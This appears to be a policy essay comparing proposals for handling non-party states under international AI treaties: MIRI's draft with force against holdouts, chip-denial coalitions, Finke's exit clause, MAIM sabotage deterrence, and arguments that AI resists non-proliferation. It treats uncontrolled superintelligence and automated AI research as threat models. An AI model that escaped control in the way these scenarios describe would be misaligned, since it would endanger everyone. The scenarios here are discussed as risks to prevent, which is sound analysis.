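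It is less clear what would happen to a non-party that only owned a lot of chips. Article XII requires evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence. But the commentary on chip sales lists the ability to make and hold chips "without a protective response from other states" as a benefit of joining, which suggests that other states might act against an outsider with a large cluster.

### Leaving the agreement

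A party may leave either agreement on the same ground as under the nuclear treaty, but it must give twelve months' notice instead of three. During those months, under international supervision, it must hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. After that, it is subject to protective actions like any other non-party.

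The drafters say the withdrawal clause goes beyond the terms they could readily find in past treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea. A state that leaves in order to build superintelligence has little reason to spend a year giving up the means, which makes the clause depend heavily on the threat of force. As stronger options, the commentary suggests that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or that manufacturers could make chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing the chips' licences.

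Members would also have had to gather their chips into declared facilities, which makes the chips easier to inspect and to destroy. The book's commentary cites Natanz and Fordow, the two sites where Iran agreed to keep its working centrifuges and which Israel and the United States struck in June 2025. A government could take this as a reason not to join. Iran's diplomats made much the same complaint at the 2026 review conference.

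### Non-membership for a time, the capability never

Refusing to sign is not an offence under either draft. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, would probably never be a party because of its disputed status. It is not a party to the nuclear treaty either, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States. Both drafts recommend the same approach for Taiwan, so the most important non-member would follow the rules without signing.

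In its May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, MIRI expects membership to grow in stages. The United States and China would start with modest steps such as tracking chips at home, then negotiate limits and test how to verify them. Other countries would join later, and persuading the remaining holdouts would come last.

MIRI does not think holdouts are harmless in the meantime. In its post on non-parties it lists a range of ways they could weaken the agreement, besides the obvious one of building superintelligence:

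- Members have to pay to monitor them, which is a particular burden for small countries and could put them off joining.
- Members could secretly move their own forbidden research to a non-party state, and the suspicion of this would damage trust.
- The number of people who can advance frontier AI is small, so a holdout could gain a lot by attracting even a few of them.
- A holdout might make a dash for superintelligence, and members who doubted that anyone could stop it might abandon the agreement and race as well.
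- A holdout might build a model more capable than any in the member states, short of superintelligence, which would make simply running AI more dangerous.
- Research on chips and algorithms could continue there, so that dangerous training would need fewer chips.
- Companies there could undercut companies that bear the costs of compliance, and companies in both places would lobby against joining.

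A holdout could harm treaty members even if it had no wish to build superintelligence. India's bomb did not make Japanese exporters less competitive, but a country with loosely regulated AI companies could put companies in member states at a disadvantage every day. MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from non-parties and restricting their supplies. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. The nuclear treaty relied on a similar incentive, which the 2008 waiver for India weakened.

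MIRI nevertheless concludes that "Partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", because a coalition that controlled the chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and disrupt a forbidden project elsewhere. It considers it vital that countries with very large stocks of chips join, and says that if China, the United States and their close allies were all members, no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. The conclusion is much more persuasive for small and medium-sized holdouts than for large ones.

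The claim also holds only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 H100s could do that in about a week. Progress would presumably slow if the leading countries stopped their research, and a holdout's chips would wear out without replacements. MIRI thinks that a state with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Even so, a ban on chip sales would constrain a holdout less the longer it continued its research.

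### Coercion without consent

Yudkowsky had proposed force against non-parties before either draft existed. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a 2023 essay for *TIME*, he discussed the possibility that a country outside an agreement was building a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He wrote that governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His proposal would allow force earlier than Article XII does, because building the cluster would be enough to justify a strike.

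Vice responded with the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky replied that he had not called for a nuclear first strike, or for using nuclear weapons on data centres. He wanted governments to say plainly what they would do, so that a rival would not wrongly expect them to back down. But he had also written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, so the headline had some basis.

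One objection is that a holdout never agreed to the treaty. A commenter on a reposted copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-signatory that has not attacked anyone. Both draft AI treaties would deny non-signatories the legal freedom that India, Pakistan and Israel had to build nuclear weapons.

Article XII's legal answer is self-defence. It cites a state's right to defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter and extends that right to pre-emptive action, on the ground that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. That extension is contentious, and a treaty among some states cannot settle it for the rest. The moral answer is easier to accept, at least for someone who accepts the premises. A state that builds an uncontrollable superintelligence puts billions of people at risk, and they have not consented either. If the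 risk is much smaller than MIRI believes, this argument is much weaker, and a coalition would be using force to stop other countries from developing a useful technology.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky grants that all law ultimately rests on force, but thinks that lawful force differs in an important way from other violence. This distinction supports the use of force under a treaty better than it supports a lone attack on a data centre. It is less helpful in justifying force against a holdout, because the treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it.

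### The risk of war

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that governments would rarely have to use force. In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", a piece for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood the danger would want to join a ban because its leaders want to live. They note that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. They concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it believed that superintelligence offered a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, and that even a leader who believed them would hesitate to defy an alliance of major powers that saw the project as a threat to their lives.

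This is in tension with the argument from a 10 percent risk. A risk of that size may well persuade cautious governments to stop, but it is close to the odds at which Yudkowsky and Soares expect a reckless government to gamble. If most governments came to believe the risk was about 10 percent, a strong coalition could still face a few determined holdouts, and the coalition would have to rely on enforcement much more than Yudkowsky and Soares hope.

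MIRI also presents its agreement as a way to avoid war. Governments that came to fear superintelligence might attack each other's projects with or without a treaty, and the agreement would give them inspections, a process for disputes and milder penalties to try first. Spelling out the threat should also reduce miscalculation. This argument is reasonable for members but weaker for a non-party, which gets the warning without the inspections or dispute procedures.

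If a state pressed ahead anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that treaty members might have to use military force, and that saving the human race would justify even the war that could follow if the other side escalated. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as evidence that the world already enforces treaties this way. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which left it, all have them now, so they would be among the most dangerous states to bomb if they stayed out of an AI treaty.

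## The view that a coalition can leave holdouts behind

Several proposals would let a state stay outside an AI treaty without threatening to attack it. Members would make membership valuable, keep the best chips and the richest markets for themselves, and rely on outsiders being too far behind to matter. MIRI's drafts also restrict trade, but they allow sabotage and military force as well. A coalition that rules out sabotage and force depends heavily on how long trade restrictions can hold an outsider back.

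### Chips in exchange for rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing nuclear technology, proposes a coalition of states. Members would hold their developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to common safety standards. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would withhold chips, chip-making equipment, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models from non-members.

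A non-member would lose access to all this, but the plan includes no use of force against it. O'Keefe wants to stop non-members from building, buying or stealing dangerous systems "except under conditions multilaterally set" by the members. That exception resembles the 2008 waiver for India, and a friendly holdout would presumably ask for it.

A coalition could leave holdouts behind because so few countries can make advanced chips. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with the nuclear trade, where each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*,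 thinks that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States could lead the effort, since Taiwan's chip factories depend on their technology. They would allow sales only to countries that keep track of their chips and regulate how people use them. Belfield's version, the Secure Chips Agreement, would require an international agency to certify a state's AI regulation before the state could import advanced chips.

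Outsiders would be in roughly the position India was in between 1992 and 2008, when it was cut off from most nuclear trade but could carry on because it made its own plutonium. A holdout that could make its own advanced chips could do the same. O'Keefe concedes that his plan would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside.

He also worries that a state could join Chips for Peace, collect chips and model weights, and then withdraw, much as India used supplies meant for peaceful purposes to build its first bomb. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes subsidised use of models, computing capacity for running them, and cash. Cloud access looks safest because the provider can cut it off, but some governments would resent depending on the provider.

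### Closing the market

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies, as meeting minimum standards. In the paper's sketch, a certified state would license training runs above about 10^24 operations and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified states would not sell chips or models to uncertified ones, or import products whose supply chains include AI from them. A small state that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

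The model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines but cannot punish anyone. The United States, though, can bar a country's airlines from its airports if that oversight falls short. Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. By their count, 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. The increase is good evidence that market pressure can change what governments do, but it took ten years, and about a quarter of countries still fell short.

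Market pressure works best on a holdout that wants to sell AI abroad. A government that wanted superintelligence for its own power would lose much less from it. Trager and colleagues also limit their scheme to civilian AI, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. Similar rules limited to civilian nuclear technology would not have required India, Pakistan and Israel to declare their bombs.

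A government that punishes an outsider usually hurts itself too, so each would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with outsiders could lose its own certificate. They admit that this could backfire if an important market left, because others might follow. If the United States withdrew, for example, every remaining member would have to stop buying American AI or give up its certificate, and many would probably choose American AI. A rule that isolates a small holdout could therefore break up the coalition if the holdout is large.

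### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and draws on them to propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". Government AI safety institutes would periodically examine models above a training compute threshold during their development. Auditors would also check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the member state would have to ensure that development paused. The institutes would set the threshold, which the reviewed proposals put anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations.

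They say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective. They expect trade and shared benefits to attract other countries, and think trade restrictions like those of Trager and colleagues would be a powerful incentive if both powers adopted them. Members would track chip sales and watch for data centres remotely, which might reveal a build-up in a non-party. But their provisions include no measure against a non-party that goes ahead using its own chips.

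While the audits go well, the members' models keep improving and a holdout has to work to catch up. It has a better chance when an institute orders a pause, because the members then have a model they consider too dangerous to develop further, while the holdout can keep working towards one like it.

### Finke's four months

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what members should be able to do when a holdout is about to catch up. He imagines an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train a model, while some states outside the agreement have much less capability, but not a negligible amount. He considers this a pessimistic case because he expects members to press every capable state to sign. He also assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's acquisition of computing power.

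In Finke's scenario, a non-party that is far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. He takes the limit to be roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The fastest planned construction time for a site of that size, about a gigawatt, is 12 months, but developers have finished one frontier facility in about four. Members need to be free of the cap before the holdout can overtake them, so Finke recommends letting states leave on four months' notice. That notice period is fairly ordinary, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

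The calculation leaves members little time to react. Suppose a member takes two months to notice the construction and decide to leave, and is free of the cap six months after construction starts. If the data centre took four months to build, the cap would still bind the member for two months after it opened. If construction took 12 months, the member would be free six months before the data centre opened. Under the 12-month notice in MIRI's drafts, even a member that reacted on the first day would be bound for eight months after a four-month build. The wait need not be disastrous, because the holdout has at first only matched the cap, and members can train up to the cap too. It becomes dangerous once the holdout builds more. Finke also warns that construction times could shorten.

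MIRI wants members to stop a holdout, and it requires any member that leaves to give up its large clusters. Finke assumes that members may not be able to stop the holdout, so his treaty lets them keep their chips and resume the race. The treaty can tolerate a holdout only while its capability stays behind that of the members. Once the holdout catches up, the exit clause lets each member leave in an orderly way, and the agreement may not survive.

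The members would also watch one another. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China gave notice of withdrawal and the United States waited four months to follow, the United States could lose more than half of that lead. Each would therefore have a strong reason to give notice as soon as the other did. Either could also use a holdout's new data centre as a pretext for an exit it already wanted.

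Finke includes the withdrawal clause largely because of holdouts, and would not recommend one if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Members might still be able to leave without the clause, because Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty in rare cases when circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks a non-party's realistic chance of overtaking the members would be a likely example.

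### How restraint can help the holdout

A cap or a pause slows the members but not the outsider. MIRI argues that under any partial agreement, the cautious countries stop while the reckless ones continue. The gap may also close faster than the number of chips suggests, because, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out, a given dangerous capability needs less hardware over time. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold saving each year, which may be too low. A later MIRI analysis, from December 2025, suggests that the saving might be 60-fold a year for developers catching up to existing models. At that rate, the hardware needed would fall a hundredfold in less than 14 months instead of about four years.

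Members could instead keep improving their own models, as Chips for Peace would allow, so that the holdout never closes the gap. But a holdout can become dangerous without catching up. If the members' best model this year can help someone make a biological weapon, a holdout two years behind could have a similar model in two years, unless chip controls slow it further. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) is unenthusiastic about non-proliferation for this reason, at least while frontier capabilities keep advancing at roughly the present pace. A coalition therefore risks losing its lead if it restrains itself and risks making dangerous capabilities easier for outsiders to obtain if it does not, and none of these proposals fully resolves this problem.

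Chip controls could also undermine themselves. According to a 2023 article in Foreign Policy, broad restrictions might end American firms' dominance of the market, and with it the leverage that the controls depend on. How well chip controls work in practice is a separate and much-disputed question.

The proposers have replies. O'Keefe would consider admitting China, though he builds his coalition around American allies. Belfield relies on scale to keep most states out. He expected frontier training runs by 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a good argument that most states can't match the frontier, but a weaker one that they can't reach a fixed level of danger. Belfield also says his case becomes much weaker if algorithms improve significantly or if developers learn to spread training across many sites. Finke notes that large-scale monitoring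 of computing power might give members the warning they lack in his scenario.

Members might also feel safer staying if they could return to the race quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that only verify how members use their chips with agreements that build restrictions into the chips. Members can defect more suddenly from a verification-only agreement, but their rivals can also respond quickly. With built-in restrictions, a state that had secretly learned to remove them could build up a lead while the others worked out how to unlock their own chips. A holdout with unrestricted chips would have a similar advantage from the start.

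### What has changed since 2024

Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023, and O'Keefe and Scharre in 2024. Belfield's paper appeared in July 2025 but dates from September 2024. All four assumed that the United States would build a system of AI regulation and chip controls that allies could join. Belfield drew on reporting rules in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

That same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that was the nearest thing to a worldwide system of chip access. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), close allies would face almost no restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would get no chips. Most other countries fell in between. By May the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect. This is a bad sign for any coalition that depends on denying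 chips, because the main supplier would have to keep roughly the same policy for many years.

Countries outside an American-led coalition also have more alternatives. O'Keefe expected competition from Chinese offers of technology with fewer conditions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a China-backed body, open to any sovereign state, that emphasises access and development. The body is betting that many states will prefer "an organization that asks only that they be sovereign". The more such a body can offer, the less a state loses by turning down American chips that come with safety rules.

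The later proposals by Scholefield and colleagues and by Finke include China in the agreement. This removes the most capable potential holdout on paper, but the proposals have no plan for getting China to sign. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, from late 2025, proposes an agreement that starts without either superpower and takes effect once members have at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI with non-members and add sanctions as a non-member's research became more dangerous. A superpower that joined could seriously weaken its rivals, which might persuade them to follow. But the United States could press members one at a time to defect, and each would have to decide whether the others would share the burden of resisting.

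According to that proposal, economic pressure would probably not be enough once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach. In extreme cases, the proposed agreement would let members treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat and claim a right of self-defence.

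## The view that the threat of sabotage can take the place of a treaty

MIRI's agreement and the coalition proposals both begin with governments signing something. In March 2025, three Americans argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that the great powers could hold each other back without signing anything. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project, which may deter it from trying.

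### Why a state would sabotage a rival

If a rival state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear arsenals. If it loses control, the system threatens everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think a government that saw its survival at stake either way would act before it knew whether the rival would keep control. Their argument requires less agreement than MIRI's, since it also applies to a government that expects superintelligence to obey its makers.

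The project that worries them most is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that matches a world-class researcher but works 100 times as fast. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. If the United States started a recursion seven months before China, which is about the lead Finke gives it, it would make almost six years of progress, measured at the old pace, before China began.

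Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses. It starts with espionage and covert interference with training, then moves up to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They say they are describing incentives that governments already have, and deny that they are calling for attacks on anyone.

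They are less clear about whether the standoff exists yet. In the paper's abstract they write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they expect it to become the default as governments recognize the possibility.

### Keeping the standoff stable

The paper proposes several measures to stop sabotage from turning into war. Governments should tell their rivals which actions they would respond to and how, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a larger attack. They should improve their ability to disrupt projects without missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. They should also let rivals inspect data centres, which would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. In time, AI systems could carry out the inspections and report only whether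 a site complied, without revealing its secrets.

The strangest recommendation from Hendrycks and colleagues is that states should leave their data centres vulnerable to sabotage. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could attack and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying data centres. They estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one.

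Inspections and limits on fortification look a lot like a treaty, although the paper presents MAIM as a way to get stability "without lengthy treaty negotiations". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. So sabotage can replace a treaty only in the least stable version. The stable version is fairly close to MIRI's agreement between the United States and China, but would restrict much less.

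Hendrycks and Khoja differ from MIRI about what comes first. They think governments will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage would supply one. Hendrycks and colleagues had already rejected a voluntary moratorium, arguing that militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. They hope the standoff would lead to better relations and then to a slow, internationally supervised attempt at superintelligence, with the benefits shared, rather than last for decades.

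### Prevention in place of retaliation

Despite its name, MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, a state may own as many weapons as it likes and its rivals threaten to retaliate if it uses them, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act before it has the capability. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

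Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody carries out the threat. Governments could carry out the milder steps in MAIM many times, as they already do with espionage. The risk is that they would have to act on a judgement about what a project might become. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

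Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, identifiable attackers, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, including whether a strike would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are standards for retaliation, and that a state does not need to know who sabotaged its project to be deterred by the prospect of losing it. That is a good answer on attribution, but a state that threatens prevention still needs some idea of what it will prevent and some means of seeing it.

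### What becomes of the holdout

MAIM has no members, so India could not stay outside it as it stayed outside the NPT. A state that started a recursion would become a target even if it had joined every AI agreement, while one that ran only ordinary AI services would in principle have little to fear even if it had signed nothing. The United States would not be exempt. Hendrycks and Khoja think an American recursion would gravely concern even its allies, since a loss of control would endanger them too.

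Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate policy for "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They do not trust these actors to respond to threats, so they would deny them advanced chips and dangerous models. Governments would track the chips and stop smuggling, companies would protect model weights from theft by terrorists and insiders, and an international agreement would forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. They expect China to cooperate for the same reason Washington wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material. They do not think American companies could keep their weights from a superpower's spies without crippling themselves.

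The paper says little about countries like India, Israel and Pakistan, which are neither AI superpowers nor, to most governments, pariahs. But it favours a world in which several "responsible states" have AI that could be turned into weapons, so such countries could presumably keep powerful models as long as they did not try to leap ahead. Washington treated Israel and Pakistan in a fairly similar way, tolerating their nuclear programmes as long as they did not test. The paper also does not specify who decides which states are responsible.

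A country that is far behind in AI could also be one of the most dangerous enforcers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. Countries without serious cyber or military forces would have no comparable influence, whereas a treaty might at least give them a vote and access to inspectors' reports.

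### Whether anyone would see it in time

A state can sabotage a rival's AI project only if it notices the project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that Washington or Beijing could watch the other well enough. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much and are harder to spot. He cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which surprised senior officials in Washington. DeepSeek had used much less infrastructure than American developers used for their leading models.

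A government could overestimate or underestimate the threat from a rival's project. In Arnold's examples, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or they might miss a new model design until it was too late. Espionage is also a poor substitute for inspection, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the rival's work as well. Each government would have reasons to hide its work and understate its progress.

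Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true but does not help MAIM much, because MAIM relies on governments acting correctly on what they see. A treaty with inspectors would reduce this problem among its members, but members would still have to watch a holdout with satellites and spies. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect rivals to have time, because most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

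Inspections might help, but David Abecassis finds the reasoning circular in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives his own views and not the institute's. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But the threat is believable only if a government can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and that requires inspections. The government could instead threaten something easier to find, such as other AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

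### Where to draw the line

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state moves towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks draws the line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems willing to test that threshold.

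Their example shows that ambiguity can deter, but most governments have no ordinary reason to shut down the American power grid, whereas AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate their research. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most of the leading companies plan to do so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development have arguably begun, given how much engineering coding agents now do. A company could reduce the human share of the work from half to a tenth and then to a hundredth without giving rivals an obvious moment to object.

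Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering computing power in large data centres, since outsiders can monitor both. He admits that this would delay some of AI's benefits. This line would also apply to a holdout that merely owned many chips, so deterrence would restrict about as much as MIRI's treaty does.

### Sabotage that only delays

Abecassis's other main objection is that sabotage may not stop a determined state. Developers monitor a model closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he cites, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed progress, but he had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks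 or even strikes stopped it, though he notes that the sample is limited.

Losing the project is a weak punishment, because a state that stops voluntarily loses it too. Suppose success is worth 100 to a government, trying costs 10, and rivals have some chance of stopping the project. Trying is worthwhile unless that chance is above 90 percent. If the rivals could also impose a penalty of 50 whenever they stopped the project, a 60 percent chance would be enough to deter the government. This is roughly why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from sabotaging projects towards threatening everything else a rival values, which he considers much more dangerous.

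Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be useful even against a state that continued its AI project despite the threat. Rivals could escalate gradually to show how far they were prepared to go, and could save their harshest threats for the riskiest methods, which would give the state a reason to choose safer ones. The state would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its sites, others would at least know what it intended.

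How much a delay helps depends on the purpose of the sabotage. If the aim is to stop the United States from pulling far ahead of China, a six-month delay could erase most of a seven-month lead, and stealing the model might work as well. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a system that nobody can control, the same delay only postpones the danger unless governments use the time to solve the control problem or reach an agreement. MAIM therefore addresses the fear of domination better than the fear of losing control, which drives the strictest treaty proposals.

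### Hidden and fortified projects

A state might also protect its project from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could spread training across many sites or build underground, and rebuild whatever they lost. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading AI projects are hard to protect from sabotage. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in sites so large and hot that they are hard to bury, and protecting them would slow a developer down while its competitors carried on. Supporters of this view accept that technology could change this. One of them, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states which valued stability might agree to keep their computing power centralised even if they no longer had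 to. That would again require an agreement, which a holdout could decline to join.

### The danger of escalation

A state that threatens sabotage can be deterred from carrying it out. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the American nuclear posture review of 2018 said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. The taboo against such attacks may have weakened since they wrote, because data centres came under attack in 2026.

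The incentives could be even worse in a crisis. Arnold describes how each side may decide to attack first because it expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is close. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably prevent the strike, which is a reason to speed up. He and two RAND colleagues had warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

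Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. In their view, the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, and sabotage in response is closer to self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rendall and colleagues take a middle position. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI was plainly improving itself very quickly.

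Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25 percent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States backs down. They also imply about a 17 percent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down, in which case one nuclear-armed state would have attacked another's AI industry and neither would yet have given way. The numbers are only one researcher's guesses, but they show how much the case for MAIM depends on whether the United States would back down.

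### Reassurance and resilience

Some newer work tries to reduce the temptation to strike. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Each would keep up in AI, watch the other closely, and protect its own systems by dispersing and hardening them, the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise proposes making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it.

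Another approach is to make American power less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways to do this, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. Delaney considers a similar idea but doubts that any American promise could bind a government that had become too powerful for others to hold to account.

These proposals could reassure a government that fears domination by a rival. They do much less for one that fears an uncontrolled superintelligence, because a rival with peaceful intentions can still lose control of its AI. A promise not to pre-empt would oblige other states to leave the project alone even so.

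## The view that holdouts cannot be stopped and can be lived with

MIRI proposes striking a dangerous holdout, the coalition proposals rely on outpacing it, and MAIM relies on threatening its data centres. Another group of writers thinks non-proliferation is the wrong model for AI. They argue that nobody can keep powerful AI from spreading for long, and that governments should spend their effort on withstanding the harm it does. They rarely discuss holdouts because they do not want a non-proliferation treaty for AI. But their arguments imply that a state outside such a treaty would matter about as much as India, Pakistan or Israel does outside the nuclear one, or less.

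### Why the bomb is a poor model

The argument goes back at least to Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both study military technology, give a fuller version in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They start from the point that AI has uses in almost every industry. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and governments care about nuclear technology mostly because of the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn do not think AI is a weapon, and they expect even most of its military uses to be things like decision support.

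A state would therefore give up much more by accepting a ban than by renouncing the bomb, and more states would presumably refuse. In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Steven Koonin (2026) expects oncologists, farmers and software developers to lobby against restraint, and he doubts that any government could resist them indefinitely, even one that had signed the treaty. A treaty that let members keep today's models would preserve many of the benefits he lists, but members would still give up future ones.

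Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI is hard to withhold. The nuclear regime is in effect an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn doubt that AI chips do, because smugglers have moved them into China and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Companies also profit from making their models widely available.

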